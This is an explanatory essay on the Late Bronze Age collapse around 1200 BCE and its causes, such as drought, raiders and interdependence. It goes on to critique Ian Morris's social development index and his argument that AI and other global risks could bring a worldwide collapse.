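# The Late Bronze Age collapse as a warning about AI

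## What collapsed around 1200 BCE, and what survived?

The Late Bronze Age collapse was the destruction, abandonment and decline of states and cities around the Eastern Mediterranean, mostly between about 1220 and 1170 BCE. The historian Ian Morris cites it as evidence that long periods of growth can reverse, and he counts AI among the threats that could cause a worse collapse in today's single global economy.

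In the thirteenth century BCE, four large powers dominated the region. The Hittites ruled Anatolia (roughly modern Turkey) and the northern Levant, the coastland of modern Syria and Lebanon. Egypt held the Nile valley and the southern Levant. Assyria controlled northern Mesopotamia, and Babylon, under the Kassite dynasty, controlled the south. The kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece, on the region's western edge, were tiny by comparison. The ancient historian Devereaux notes in *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction* that the core of a major Greek palace town would fit inside one Egyptian temple complex.

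### Palaces and bronze

All of these states had, to differing degrees, a palace economy, in which a royal centre collected much of the surplus and used it to pay officials, soldiers and craftsmen. The palace economy of Pylos, in south-western Greece, is known in unusual detail because the fire that destroyed the palace around 1200 BCE baked its clay tablets and so preserved them. The tablets record accounts, mostly for a single year, in Linear B, a script for early Greek.

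The bronze accounts show that palace officials weighed out metal to village smiths, recorded the amounts and expected finished goods, probably weapons, in return. Montecchi (2012) counts about 185 smiths, who received 3.5 kilograms each on average, enough for a few days' work. A separate tablet lists a total of 1,092 kilograms, though some scholars doubt that it belongs with these allotments. Montecchi cites an estimate that five kilograms made 14 swords or spears, so 1,092 kilograms would have armed about 3,000 men. Officials distributed wool to weavers in a similar way, and Pylos had perhaps 750 of them.

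Scholars differ on how much of ordinary life passed through the palace. Devereaux thinks that in most of these societies kings and temples owned most of the land and employed most people who did not farm. Specialists on Greece give the palace a smaller role. Palaima (2004) notes that the roughly 1,000 tablets from Pylos refer to only 4,000 or 5,000 people, in a territory of 50,000 to 100,000, and argues that most inhabitants answered to local chiefs and felt the palace's influence only occasionally. Even the smiths worked for the palace only part of the time, and Montecchi finds no evidence that it had a monopoly on metal. Nakassis, Parkinson and Galaty (2011) argue in *Redistributive Economies from a Theoretical and Cross-Cultural Perspective* that goods in such systems mostly flowed upward, to support the elite and its retainers. The palaces never pooled a whole community's produce and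 shared it out again.

For Greece the narrower account seems right, though scribes recorded only what the palace wanted to track. That account also affects what "collapse" can mean. When a palace burned, its king, scribes and luxury workshops disappeared too, but for a farmer a day's walk away, little may have changed except that the palace no longer collected taxes.

Armies were less self-sufficient than farmers. They needed bronze, which is about ten parts copper to one part tin, and the two metals are almost never found in the same place. A king who wanted spears therefore had to deal with foreigners, including some who might become his enemies. Rulers also wanted exotic goods to keep their nobles loyal. The Amarna letters are nearly 400 clay tablets addressed to the pharaohs in the mid-fourteenth century BCE. ISAC, the University of Chicago's institute for the study of ancient cultures,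 describes them as a record of royal gift exchange and international trade.

A ship that sank off Uluburun, on the southern coast of Turkey, late in the same century shows the scale of the trade. *The Uluburun Tin Ingots and the Shipment of Tin by Sea* (Pulak 2009) describes a vessel about 15 metres long carrying about ten tons of copper and one ton of tin, the right proportions for 11 tons of bronze. That is ten times the total on the Pylos tablet and, on the same estimate, enough for about 30,000 swords or spears. The ship also carried half a ton of resin, nearly 300 glass ingots, ebony logs, hippopotamus teeth, an elephant tusk and stacks of Cypriot pottery.

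Pulak infers from the crew's lamps, cooking wares and stone anchors that the ship came from a port on or near the Carmel coast, in what is now northern Israel. Most of the copper was Cypriot. Mycenaean belongings on board suggest that two high-ranking Greeks were escorting the cargo to the Aegean. Most of the tin was in pieces cut from larger ingots long before loading, so it had probably already changed hands several times.

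*Tin from Uluburun shipwreck shows small-scale commodity exchange fueled continental tin supply* (Powell, Frachetti and colleagues, 2022) uses isotopes and trace elements to match about a third of the ship's tin to ores in Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. Science News' *Complex supply chains may have appeared more than 3,000 years ago* reports that most of the rest came from the Taurus Mountains of south-eastern Turkey, where communities under Hittite control probably gathered it. Other researchers doubt that the chemistry can identify the tin's origin so firmly. If the match is correct, a Greek king's weapons depended partly on Central Asian herders who dug tin with stone hammers, and on every middleman in between.

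The Uluburun ship sank more than a century before the palaces fell, so it is evidence for the trade in good times. A smaller ship carrying scrap bronze, at least 34 copper ingots and some tin sank nearby, at Cape Gelidonya, around 1200 BCE. Ships were evidently still carrying metal along that coast close to the time of the collapse, but two wrecks are too few to show whether the volume of trade had fallen.

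### The breakdown, region by region

The first signs of trouble appear in Greece, where the Mycenaeans were strengthening their fortifications by about 1250 BCE and Thebes had already suffered some destruction. Devereaux dates the fall of practically every palace centre in Greece to between about 1200 and 1180. Pylos fell somewhat later than Mycenae and Tiryns, judging by the pottery. The palace at Tiryns burned, but the town around it survived and slowly shrank.

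The aftermath was harsher in Greece than anywhere else. Large-scale building in stone stopped for more than four centuries, most people left the towns, and the Greeks lost writing. Their script, Linear B, had been used for palace accounts, and nobody needed it once the palaces were gone. Athens is a notable exception because people went on living there without a break, although nobody knows whether it ever had a palace.

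The Hittite empire was already under pressure from Assyria and Egypt in the late 1200s, and by about 1170 it was gone. Millek (2023), in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, concludes that the inhabitants of the capital, Hattusa, had left before the fires, which burned some of the monumental buildings and spared others. Troy, on the Aegean coast of Anatolia, burned too, but people rebuilt it. A branch of the Hittite royal family continued to rule at Carchemish, in northern Syria, one of several small successor kingdoms.

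Ugarit, a rich port on the Syrian coast whose king was a Hittite vassal, burned around 1190. The tablets that survived the fire include letters in which the king begs his overlords for troops. Millek finds clear signs of battle there, with dozens of weapons scattered through streets and open spaces in a residential quarter. Farther down the coast, Byblos and Sidon show no destruction from this period. Both remained major cities, and Tyre, a minor place in the Bronze Age, later outgrew them.

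The timing is different in the southern Levant. Devereaux sees a significant decline there, but no large destruction that he can securely date between 1220 and 1170. Millek dates several of the great fires later, with Lachish and Azekah burning around 1130 and Jaffa between 1134 and 1115. In *Destruction and the Fall of Egyptian Hegemony over the Southern Levant*, Millek notes that Egyptian control of the area may have lasted in some form until the reign of Ramesses VI in the mid-twelfth century.

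Egypt survived, but in a weakened state. Civil war broke out around 1188 and brought in a new dynasty, the Twentieth. Its second king, Ramesses III, fought off Libyans from the west around 1180. He then fought off the groups that modern historians call the Sea Peoples, in two battles within about two years. Historians still dispute what part these groups played in the wider collapse. By the end of his reign, Egypt had little power left abroad. The dynasty ended in the 1070s and the country broke up.

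Assyria lost territory but kept its heartland, and by the ninth century it was conquering the Levant. In Babylon the Kassites had more or less restored stability by the 1160s, but the Elamites, old enemies from what is now south-western Iran, overran them in the 1150s. Egypt and Mesopotamia each have no more than a few burned sites, and their great cities stayed inhabited.

### What a burned building can show

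The traditional account was far more violent. In 1993 the historian Robert Drews published a map of what he called the Catastrophe, and argued that almost every significant city in the eastern Mediterranean had been destroyed within 40 or 50 years. The evidence for this comes from destruction layers, the bands of ash or rubble left where a building or town burned or collapsed.

A destruction layer is good evidence that something happened but much weaker evidence of when. Archaeologists date it from pottery styles and radiocarbon, which often narrow the date only to a span of decades or more, so two cities that seem to have burned at the same time may have burned a generation apart. At Tell Irbid, in Jordan, radiocarbon places one fire between 1395 and 1260 BCE.

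The cause is even harder to determine, because ash looks much the same however the fire started, but the surrounding debris can help. Midea, in Greece, had fifty weapons, mainly arrowheads, scattered through its ruins, which points to an attack, though arrowheads can seldom be used to identify the attackers. At Gla, the inhabitants had largely emptied the site before someone burned the gates and the main building, so Millek suspects planned arson. Several walls at Pyla-Kokkinokremos on Cyprus lean the same way, as they would after an earthquake. A house at Lachish burned most fiercely in the kitchen, so the fire may have started there. The cause at Mycenae is unknown because early excavators dug away much of the evidence without recording it.

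Millek checked the claims of destruction against about 150 years of excavation reports. Scholars had assigned 153 destructions at 148 sites to around 1200 BCE, and he rejects 94 of them, or 61 per cent. Thirty-three belong to another date. Another 35 rest on assumption, as at Tyre, where a black layer on a floor probably came from cooking. The remaining 26 appear only in the secondary literature. One group of researchers marked Byblos on a map as a victim of the Sea Peoples without citing anything, and a fire from the eighteenth century BCE at Kaman-Kalehöyük, in Anatolia, was listed as dating from about 1200.

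Most of the 59 cases he keeps are modest. Only eight involve a whole site, while 19 involve a single building. He cannot name a cause for 36 of the 59.

The count depends partly on the dates chosen for the collapse. Millek accepts only destructions between 1225 and 1175 BCE. A range of 1250 to 1100 would restore more than a dozen of the cases he rejects as misdated, including Lachish and Azekah, but no choice of dates would restore the other 61. The idea of a single wave of destruction sweeping from Greece to the borders of Egypt in one or two generations therefore seems to be a product of careless citation and wishful dating. The collapse was patchier, and in some regions it went on for more than a century.

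The recount does much less to weaken the claim that states collapsed. Mycenae, Pylos, Thebes, Hattusa and Ugarit all remain on the shorter list, and their kingdoms ended regardless of how many towns burned. Counting fires is a poor way to measure collapse anyway, because at Hattusa the people who ran the empire had left before the city burned.

### Who recovered

Cline's *Resilience and Rebirth* (2024), an extract from the conclusions of his book *After 1177 B.C.*, compares what became of eight societies. The Mycenaeans and the Hittites collapsed almost completely. Cline calls the Assyrians and Babylonians resilient because their institutions survived, though Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended* adds that they needed centuries to regain their former standing. Egypt never regained its former standing.

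The Cypriots and the Phoenicians of Byblos, Sidon and Tyre did best. As silt filled their old harbours, the Cypriots founded new towns elsewhere. Their bronzeworkers also made technical advances that led to a regional iron industry. The Phoenicians took over sea routes from ports such as Ugarit and sailed as far as Sardinia and Iberia to trade for silver. They carried their alphabet with them, and the Greeks, who had lost the use of writing, adapted it in the eighth century BCE.

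According to Cline, the wider Mediterranean network took about four centuries after the collapse to regain anything like its old density of trade. Long-distance trade never stopped entirely during that time, and imported goods still reached Lefkandi, on the Greek island of Euboea.

Cline concludes from the survivors that societies should keep backup systems for food, trade and administration, and be able to manage on their own when trading partners fail. He admits that this is common sense, which people might offer without studying the Bronze Age. Another difficulty is that "resilient" here largely means "lasted", and the Phoenicians succeeded partly because they were lucky enough not to be burned when their competitors were.

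Some scholars would replace the word "collapse" with "transformation". The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt held that ancient civilisations do not collapse, if collapse means the complete end of a political system and the civilisation around it. Cline replies that this happened to the Mycenaeans and the Hittites, even if the Greeks kept the names of some of their gods. He also objects on moral grounds that speaking only of transition risks hiding the misery of people who lived through it. The moral point is fair, but his answer about political systems is stronger, because a state that loses its kings, archives and script has done more than change. Eisenstadt's view fits the Phoenician cities well enough, and Cline accepts that new institutions can also begin during a collapse.

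## What caused the collapse?

Devereaux reports that nearly everyone who works on the period now attributes the collapse to some mixture of drought, war, unrest and migration. They disagree about how much each cause mattered, and about whether the states fell separately or brought one another down.

### The Sea Peoples

The traditional explanation is invasion, which rests largely on the boasts of two pharaohs. Merneptah claimed to have beaten a coalition that included the Ekwesh, Lukka, Sherden and Shekelesh in about 1207 BCE. About thirty years later, Ramesses III claimed victory over the Peleset, Tjekker, Shekelesh, Denyen and Weshesh. In the later inscription, which Cline quotes in an article for the Biblical Archaeology Society, Ramesses says that no country could withstand these people. He says they cut off the Hittites, Carchemish, Cyprus and others before they camped in Syria and advanced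 on Egypt.

Ramesses had good reason to exaggerate, since a more terrible enemy made his victory greater. He was wrong about Carchemish, which survived, and the Hittite capital was largely empty by the time it burned. The names are also hard to match to real peoples. The Ekwesh may be Achaean Greeks, but Cline (2015) regards only the Peleset, the Philistines of the Bible, as securely identified.

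The letters from Ugarit are better evidence because their writers were asking for help and had no victory to boast about. One writer warns his overlord that enemy forces hold the port and have sent an advance party towards the city. In another letter, Ammurapi, the last king of Ugarit, tells the king of Cyprus that seven enemy ships have come and that Ugarit's towns are burning. He adds that his troops are away in Hittite country and his ships are off Lukka, in south-western Anatolia. Yoram Cohen, who studies the tablets, told Archaeology magazine that the enemy came from the sea and destroyed the city in a single attack.

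These appeals do not name the enemy. Some of the groups that historians class as Sea Peoples appear in Ugarit's correspondence, but in a peaceful context. Claude Schaeffer, who excavated the city, at first thought the Sea Peoples might have destroyed it. The introduction to Schaeffer (1983), *The Last Days of Ugarit*, explains that he abandoned the idea towards the end of his life.

Radiocarbon dating cannot settle what caused the collapse. *The Sea Peoples, from Cuneiform Tablets to Carbon Dating* dates a burned layer at Gibala, a town in the kingdom of Ugarit, and finds a close match with the reigns of pharaohs between 1213 and 1186 BC. This places the fire in the generation of the collapse but does not show who set it.

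Ancient DNA indicates that some of the Philistines' ancestors came from abroad. Many scholars had instead attributed the new styles at Philistine sites to trade or local imitation. *Ancient DNA sheds light on the genetic origins of early Iron Age Philistines* (Feldman et al., 2019) analyzes DNA from ten people who lived at Ashkelon, a Philistine port in what is now Israel, at various times in the Bronze and Iron Ages. Those from the early Iron Age had some European ancestry, probably from southern Europe, that the city's earlier inhabitants lacked. Most of their ancestry was still local, and within two centuries the European part was no longer detectable.

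So some migrants came from the west at about the right time, but DNA from ten people in one city cannot show how many came or whether they fought their way in. Science News' *Ancient DNA reveals the origins of the Philistines* reports that the result fits with seafarers fleeing societies that were already collapsing.

The attackers may have been a product of the collapse as well as a cause of it. Devereaux suggests that the fall of the palaces left many professional fighters without an employer, and that some of them turned to raiding while others moved as armed refugees. This is the most plausible account of the coalition that Ramesses fought. It works less well for the attack of 1207, which came before most of the Greek palaces fell, although Greece was already unsettled by then. Raiders from the sea help to explain how trouble in one country spread to the next, but they are a poor explanation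 for why people left Hattusa, which lay far inland.

Historians no longer attribute the collapse to a "Dorian invasion" of Greece by the first Greek-speakers, because the Linear B tablets were already written in Greek. They have also dropped the eruption of the Icelandic volcano Hekla as a cause, because even its earliest proposed date, 1159 BCE, is decades after the palaces began to fall.

### Drought

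The best evidence for drought comes from juniper logs that archaeologists excavated at Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa. Junipers grow less in a dry spring and summer, so a narrow ring usually marks a dry year. Manning, Kocik and colleagues measured rings from about 18 trees that were alive in 1200 BCE (*Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, 2023).

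Manning and colleagues took their threshold for a disastrous year from a modern weather station 17 kilometres from Gordion. Between 1929 and 2009, 6.25 per cent of years there had less than 250 millimetres of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals. They therefore looked for the narrowest 6.25 per cent of tree rings. Between about 1270 and 1135 BCE, such years came back to back only once, in 1198, 1197 and 1196. The dates could be off by about three years in either direction.

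Farmers in the region stored enough grain to survive one bad harvest, but a second in a row brought hunger, and a third could exhaust whatever was left. The Hittite heartland was also landlocked, and nobody could haul grain in bulk over long distances by land. Because the Hittites collected taxes in grain, a failed harvest meant less food for the army and the court as well as for the farmers.

Carbon isotopes from four of the trees point to a longer dry spell, from about 1232 to 1192. Hunger evidently began before the three-year drought, the worst part of that spell. Nine texts mention famine or grain shortages in Hittite lands, and all of them probably date from before 1200. Merneptah, who died around 1203, also quotes a plea from the king of Ugarit for grain to save his people.

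Manning and colleagues argue that drought contributed to the empire's fall but was not its only cause, and they acknowledge that they cannot establish direct causation. Their tree rings also show a similar run of three very dry years in 1494–1492 BCE, which the Hittite kingdom survived. Something else must have been different around 1197, perhaps the decades of dry weather beforehand, pressure from Assyria, or quarrels within the ruling family.

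The climate record near Pylos fits poorly with drought as the cause of the palace's destruction. In *Late Bronze Age climate change and the destruction of the Mycenaean Palace* (2017), Finné, Holmgren and colleagues studied a stalagmite from a cave on a nearby island. The chemistry of each layer depends largely on how much rain fell while it formed. The layers from around 1200–1180 BC, when the palace burned, suggest fairly wet conditions. A dry period of about 20 years, around 1250, ended two to eight decades before the fire. The lasting dry period developed gradually after 1200, was distinct by about 1150 and became severe only after about 1050.

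The lasting drought therefore began after the palace burned, or at the earliest around the same time, since the dates are uncertain by about 30 years. The earlier dry spell may have done political damage. Shortly before the end, officials at Pylos increased storage and restricted access to the palace, which Finné and colleagues read as hints of trouble. But the palace outlasted that drought by decades. The cave record is more useful for explaining why nobody rebuilt. A king needed farmers to produce a surplus that he could tax and hand out in bad years, and after 1150 that surplus kept shrinking.

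Anatolia and south-western Greece evidently had different weather around 1200 BC, though accounts of the collapse often describe a single megadrought over the whole region. Cline writes of one that lasted up to 300 years and stretched from Italy to Iran. *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* analyses pollen from Cyprus that also points to a change to drier conditions around the time of the crisis. Regional differences are not surprising, since conditions elsewhere in the Mediterranean varied when severe droughts struck Anatolia in 1607–08 and 1927–28. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience*, a 2026 study of early farming in northern Greece, cites recent surveys of the climate evidence that find a regional mixture of drought, cooling and unpredictable seasons.

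In 2026, Katherine Power and Qiong Zhang simulated 8,000 years of Mediterranean climate. Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations* (2026) reports that slow changes in the Earth's orbit gradually dried the region, and that shorter natural cycles in the Atlantic and the atmosphere sometimes coincided and made the drying much worse. The most severe droughts in the model fall between 1400 and 900 BCE, according to McCall's *Severe Droughts May Have Helped Drive the Late Bronze Age Collapse*.

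The study offers a plausible mechanism, but a 500-year window is far too wide to explain why states fell within a few decades. The palace economies flourished for much of that window's first two centuries. Power told McCall that exactly how the collapse unfolded "remains unanswered".

The effects of drought and war can also be hard to tell apart. *Fluctuations of viti- and oleiculture traditions in the Bronze and Iron Age* (2025) reports carbon isotope measurements from ancient grapes and olives in the Levant. It found signs of water stress even at sites that normally get plenty of rain, and linked this stress to armed conflict and the breakdown of farming. If that link is correct, some apparent signs of a dry climate may have been caused by neglected fields.

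Devereaux also argues for drought from the geography of the collapse. Greece, Anatolia and the Levant depended on rain and suffered most, while Egypt and Mesopotamia irrigated their fields from rivers and survived. Egypt even had grain to spare, since texts from Ugarit and Hattusa mention ships carrying Egyptian grain to hungry lands in the north.

Irrigated states tended to survive better than those that depended on rain, but there were exceptions. Cyprus and the Phoenician ports fared best of all, and they depended on rain, as did much of the Assyrian heartland. The irrigated states also had other advantages: they were large and old, and Babylonia was far from the raiders' ships. With so few states to compare, nobody can separate the effect of irrigation from the effects of size and distance. The comparison modestly supports the idea that drought made some states weaker than others, but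 it can't be used to predict which of the weak ones would fall.

### Earthquakes

In 2000 the geophysicist Amos Nur and Cline proposed that the region had suffered an "earthquake storm", a series of large earthquakes over about 50 years, each shifting stress onto neighbouring faults. Cline lists Mycenae, Troy, Akko and several towns in Jordan among the damaged sites, and excavators at some of them found people trapped under the rubble.

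Tiryns and Midea, two Greek citadels, were long among the standard examples of destruction by earthquake. In *Reassessing the Mycenaean Earthquake Hypothesis* (2018), Klaus-Günter Hinzen and colleagues re-examined both sites and concluded that an earthquake was unlikely to have destroyed either. Some towns surely suffered earthquakes, as towns in this region always have. But people usually rebuild after an earthquake, so it is unusual that nobody restored the palace at Mycenae.

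### Systems collapse

None of these disasters was new. The Hittites had lived with drought, plague, rebellion and invasion for centuries. Many scholars therefore look for the cause in how the societies were organised.

In 1979 the archaeologist Colin Renfrew made the classic argument that an early state can collapse because its parts depend on one another. Farmers feed the court, the court organises trade and defence, and trade supplies the goods that keep nobles loyal, so trouble in one part causes trouble in the others. Renfrew used catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics in which a smooth change in conditions can produce a sudden jump, to argue that a state under slowly growing strain may fall abruptly without a correspondingly large shock.

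In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter emphasized the burden of maintaining a complex society. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and specialists, all of whom must be fed. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less. Eventually a state uses so much of its resources to maintain itself that it has no reserve for the next emergency, and its subjects may do better without it. Tainter also argued that a state with strong rivals seldom gets the chance to collapse, because one of them takes it over. Rivals in an arms race therefore tend to exhaust themselves and collapse together. The Greek kingdoms, which built ever thicker walls, fit this pattern well, but the Hittites do not, because Assyria survived but never absorbed Anatolia.

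Both theories mainly concern what happens inside a state or a cluster of similar states. Cline's *1177 B.C.*, published in 2014 and revised in 2021, extends the argument to the whole eastern Mediterranean. Cline thinks its societies could perhaps have survived a drought or an invasion alone, but several disasters struck in quick succession and each made the others worse. Because the states relied on one another, the fall of one helped to topple the next. The letters show the strain. Someone in Emar, in inland Syria, wrote to Ugarit, "There is famine in our house; we will all die of hunger."

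One chapter of the book is called "A 'Perfect Storm' of Calamities?" Cline and a colleague have since argued that the phrase is misleading because it suggests unrelated disasters happened to coincide. In their account, the disasters made one another worse. Poor harvests led to fighting over the remaining food. People from ruined cities became refugees and pirates, whose attacks on shipping ruined more cities. As trade and harvests shrank, so did the revenue governments needed to pay soldiers. Trade had helped cities get through small local shortages, but it became a weakness once many cities were in trouble at the same time.

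Ugarit comes closest to a documented case. Its alliance with the Hittites was supposed to protect both sides but seems to have weakened them. Its king, Ammurapi, could not defend his towns because his army and ships were away, apparently serving his Hittite overlord. The Hittites may have suffered too, since Manning and colleagues see hints in the texts that Ugarit, short of food itself, withheld grain from them.

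The evidence is thinner for disrupted trade, the part of the story that sounds most modern. Devereaux says only that the collapse may have interrupted the supply of metals. Byblos and Sidon lost many of their trading partners and then prospered by taking over the routes. In Greece, where the breakdown began, Devereaux thinks internal strains probably brought down the first palaces, rather than a failure elsewhere.

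Ugo Bardi, a chemist who writes about resource depletion, attacks the whole approach in Resilience's *The Fall of the Mediterranean society during the Bronze age* (2015). He objects to a claim, which Cline's book quotes from the archaeologist Ken Dark, that more complex systems are more liable to collapse. Bardi replies that large organisations often outlast small ones because they can maintain more ways to correct their mistakes. The Bronze Age supports him, since Egypt and Assyria had far more elaborate governments than the little kingdoms of Greece, yet it was the Greeks who lost almost everything. Complexity alone does not make a state fragile, and its reserves and its ability to do without what it gets from others matter more.

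Bardi also complains that "several stressors" is not an explanation. He compares it to a murder mystery in which every suspect stabbed the victim. He prefers to look for one underlying cause, perhaps a failure in the tin supply, though he admits he has no proof of one. His complaint is still fair, because if any drought, fire or battle within a century counts as evidence for the theory, nothing could count against it. Egypt went through civil war and several invasions within a few decades, and its monarchy survived. Several disasters close together therefore don't always cause collapse, and the theory's proponents need to specify which combinations do.

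Better dates would help show whether one collapse set off the next. If the fall of the Hittites doomed Ugarit, the Hittites must have been failing first. Ugarit burned around 1190, after the first Greek palaces and before the last, but nobody knows what year people left Hattusa, the Hittite capital. The last known Hittite king came to the throne around 1207, and Ramesses III listed the Hittites' country among the fallen in an inscription that scholars date to either 1188 or 1177. Even at Megiddo, in the southern Levant, where archaeologists have dozens of radiocarbon dates, estimates for the end of the Bronze Age city range from about 1177 to 1130 or later.

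Most of these explanations are compatible. Drought could have weakened the Hittites, raiders could have finished off Ugarit, and an earthquake could have damaged a town that its king could no longer repair. But not all of them support a warning about interdependence. If drought ruined each state separately, the states would have fallen even without trade or alliances, and the lesson would be to store more grain. The warning applies only if there was a chain reaction, in which the failure of one state made the next more likely to fail. The evidence for that is reasonably good where raiders, refugees and military alliances spread the damage, as around Ugarit, but a chain reaction through the metals trade remains a plausible guess.

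## What does Ian Morris conclude from it about AI?

Morris, a Stanford historian, began as an archaeologist of ancient Greece. In *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), he scored the most developed societies of East and West from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE to try to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world. The collapse around 1200 BCE is one dip in those scores. He developed his expectations about machine intelligence from a projection of the same scores, and linked them to the collapse in a 2023 interview.

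### The social development index

*Social Development* (Morris 2010) defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. Morris's index adds up four traits: the energy each person captures per day (as food, fuel and everything else), organisation (measured by the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. For each trait, whichever of East and West led in 2000 CE gets 250 points, and every other society is scored in proportion. Americans in 2000 used about 230,000 kilocalories each per day, so they get the full 250 points for energy. The leading Western societies of 1300 BCE used roughly 21,500, so they get about 23.

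Nearly all the points in the ancient scores come from energy. Armies and writing together added only 0.05 points in 1300 BCE, because they are scored against modern weapons and computers. Morris stresses that a high score does not imply moral worth or happiness.

The Western score has had three long falls:

| Peak | Lowest point | Fall | Old peak passed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.23 (1300 BCE) | 22.30 (1000 BCE) | 8% | by 700 BCE |
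| 43.30 (100 CE) | 28.47 (700 CE) | 34% | by 1800 CE |
| 33.31 (1300 CE) | 29.65 (1400 CE) | 11% | by 1500 CE |

The fall is only 8 per cent, even though the Hittite empire vanished and the Greeks lost writing, partly because Morris scores only the "core", the most developed part of each region, and moves it as fortunes change. In 1300 BCE the Western core included Egypt, Mesopotamia and Anatolia, but from 1200 to 1000 BCE it was Egypt alone. The ruined countries therefore drop out of the calculation, leaving only a modest decline in Egypt, the most developed area left.

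The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Energy capture drops by about 500 kilocalories per person in each century from 1300 to 1000 BCE, then rises by the same amount in each of the next three. These round figures are an expert's estimates, and Morris thinks the margin of error may reach 10 per cent, which is more than the fall itself. The dip may still be real, since an error that inflated every score equally would leave it in place. But the main evidence that states collapsed is burned palaces and abandoned capitals, and the index adds little to it.

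### From 900 points to 5,000

The Western score rose from 170 in 1900 to 906 in 2000. Morris calculated that if East and West both kept growing at their twentieth-century rates, the East would catch up in 2103, with both at about 5,000 points. He had been looking for the date, but how high the scores would be boggled his mind (Wiblin and Harris, 2022, *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*). A rise to 5,000 points would mean more than four times as much change in one century as in all the time since the last ice age.

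Morris has called this a linear projection, but it assumes compound growth. The Western score grew about 5.3-fold in the twentieth century, and if it did so again it would reach about 4,800. If it gained the same number of points again, it would reach only about 1,640. The war-making score grew 50-fold during the century and information technology nearly 80-fold, so projecting each trait separately would bring the total to about 33,000.

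The index gives no reason to prefer one of these methods over the others, so 5,000 is a weak forecast. Morris himself treats it lightly and attaches the condition "other things being equal". His argument requires only a great deal of change, and even the lowest figure implies that, but no score can show what kind of change it would be.

Morris then considers three futures: humanity goes extinct, it turns into something unrecognisable, or it carries on much as before with better gadgets. According to a review in the magazine Quadrant, the book calls the two extreme futures "Nightfall" and "the Singularity". Morris dismisses the third because an economy that keeps growing on fossil fuels will run short of them or overheat the planet. It must therefore find new sources of energy, which would transform much else. If innovation stopped instead, people would go on burning coal and oil and keeping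 nuclear weapons, which he thinks would end in collapse.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that the world will stand still, but less reason to doubt that it will change slowly and unevenly, with solar power replacing coal while people remain recognisably human. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, made the case for stagnation by pointing out that each advance takes more researchers than the last, while birth rates are falling. Morris replied that existing computers already multiply what each person can do. Wiblin himself gave a stronger answer, that a shortage of researchers would hardly matter once machines could do the research.

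Morris admits that most historians distrust this sort of forecasting. Since the nineteenth century the profession has prized conclusions drawn from documents, which don't exist for the future. Historians who advise governments also have a poor record, and Morris cites advice to invade Iraq. He thinks the remedy is to find ways of testing rival projections against one another. To warn against assuming that tomorrow will resemble today, he tells the story of a turkey that eats well every morning until Thanksgiving. The story also counts against extrapolating from trends, since the turkey's weight would have risen steadily until then.

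### Five factors and a ceiling

In an earlier Stanford News interview, *Humanity is turning into a 'different kind of animal,' Stanford historian says*, Morris names five factors that recur in all the major collapses: uncontrollable migration, new epidemic diseases, state failure, famine and climate change. The Late Bronze Age collapse only partly fits this list. Hittite lands had drought and famine, and some migrants reached the Levant. But none of the leading explanations involves a new epidemic, and state failure is what needs explaining.

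Morris also argues that every economic system has a limit. Rome and Song China (960–1279) developed about as far as a farming society can. Their highest scores were close, at 43.3 and 42.7, and in both, people captured just over 30,000 kilocalories a day. Going further required an industrial revolution, which neither achieved. In Morris's account, both stagnated and then collapsed.

The collapse of 1200 BCE does not fit this account. The Western score was then about 24, little more than half of what farming could support, and by Roman times it had risen by almost 80 per cent without an industrial revolution. The idea could still hold if there was a lower ceiling, set by the way palaces taxed and organised people, but it is no use as a warning if historians can find a ceiling only after a society has hit it.

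Morris thinks the fossil-fuel economy may be near its limit, so that this century will be a race between innovation, which includes AI, and a new dark age. A 2010 review of his book *Why the West Rules*, titled *Why the west rules*, gives much the same account. It credits computing power and bioscience with driving the transformation and lists the dangers as environmental catastrophe, pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is the west still the best*, Morris lists the greatest challenges as nuclear weapons, climate change, mass migration, epidemics and shortages of food and water, but does not include AI.

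### One global experiment

By October 2023 Morris had added machine intelligence to the threats. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that civilisation might crash, perhaps in a nuclear war, and later resume its rise. Morris's answer amounts to five steps:

1. Development rises over the long run, but sometimes it falls for centuries. Around 1200 BCE, states collapsed over most of the region between Greece, western Iran and Egypt. Population crashed too, and recovery took centuries.
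2. As societies have grown, collapses have become more abrupt and have cost more points on the index.
3. Recovery has nevertheless become faster, because no collapse has ever covered the whole planet. Europe and East Asia put the Second World War behind them within 50 years, helped by the fact that the war had not devastated North America.
4. Humanity once ran tens of thousands of local experiments and now runs a single global one. Global warming, nuclear war and machine intelligence all operate on that scale.
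5. If the global experiment fails, the result will be a crash "with nowhere in the world left outside it" to put things right.

The first step is sound, though Morris overstates how complete the collapse was, since Egypt, Assyria and the Elamites all survived it.

His own index only weakly supports the second and third steps. The score did fall far more during Rome's decline than in the collapse of 1200 BCE, both in points and as a percentage. But the later falls were smaller, at about 15 per cent in China after 1200 CE and 11 per cent in the West after 1300. Rome's decline was also gradual, since the Western score took six centuries to reach its lowest point.

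Recovery was slowest after the fall of Rome. The West took about 1,700 years to regain Rome's score, compared with about 600 to regain its score of 1300 BCE. China then needed five or six centuries to make up its loss, and the West needed two after 1300 CE. The Second World War, Morris's best example of a quick recovery, does not show up in the index because he scores only one year in each century. Recoveries may well have become faster in the past thousand years, but there are too few cases to establish a rule.

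Even the number of collapses is uncertain. In a hostile review of Morris's book, Duchesne (2011) counts seven regular crises, in 2200, 1750, 1200 and 800 BCE and 540, 1250 and 1645 CE. At four of the seven, neither the Eastern nor the Western score falls.

Duchesne mainly complains that Morris slights Europe, and much of the review defends Western culture in ways unrelated to collapse. His one relevant objection is that Morris's definition of the West, which includes every society descended from the early farmers of the Fertile Crescent, is arbitrary. Under that definition, the Western line runs from Egypt through Rome and the early Islamic world to the United States, so a "recovery" may only mean that different people somewhere else have passed the old score.

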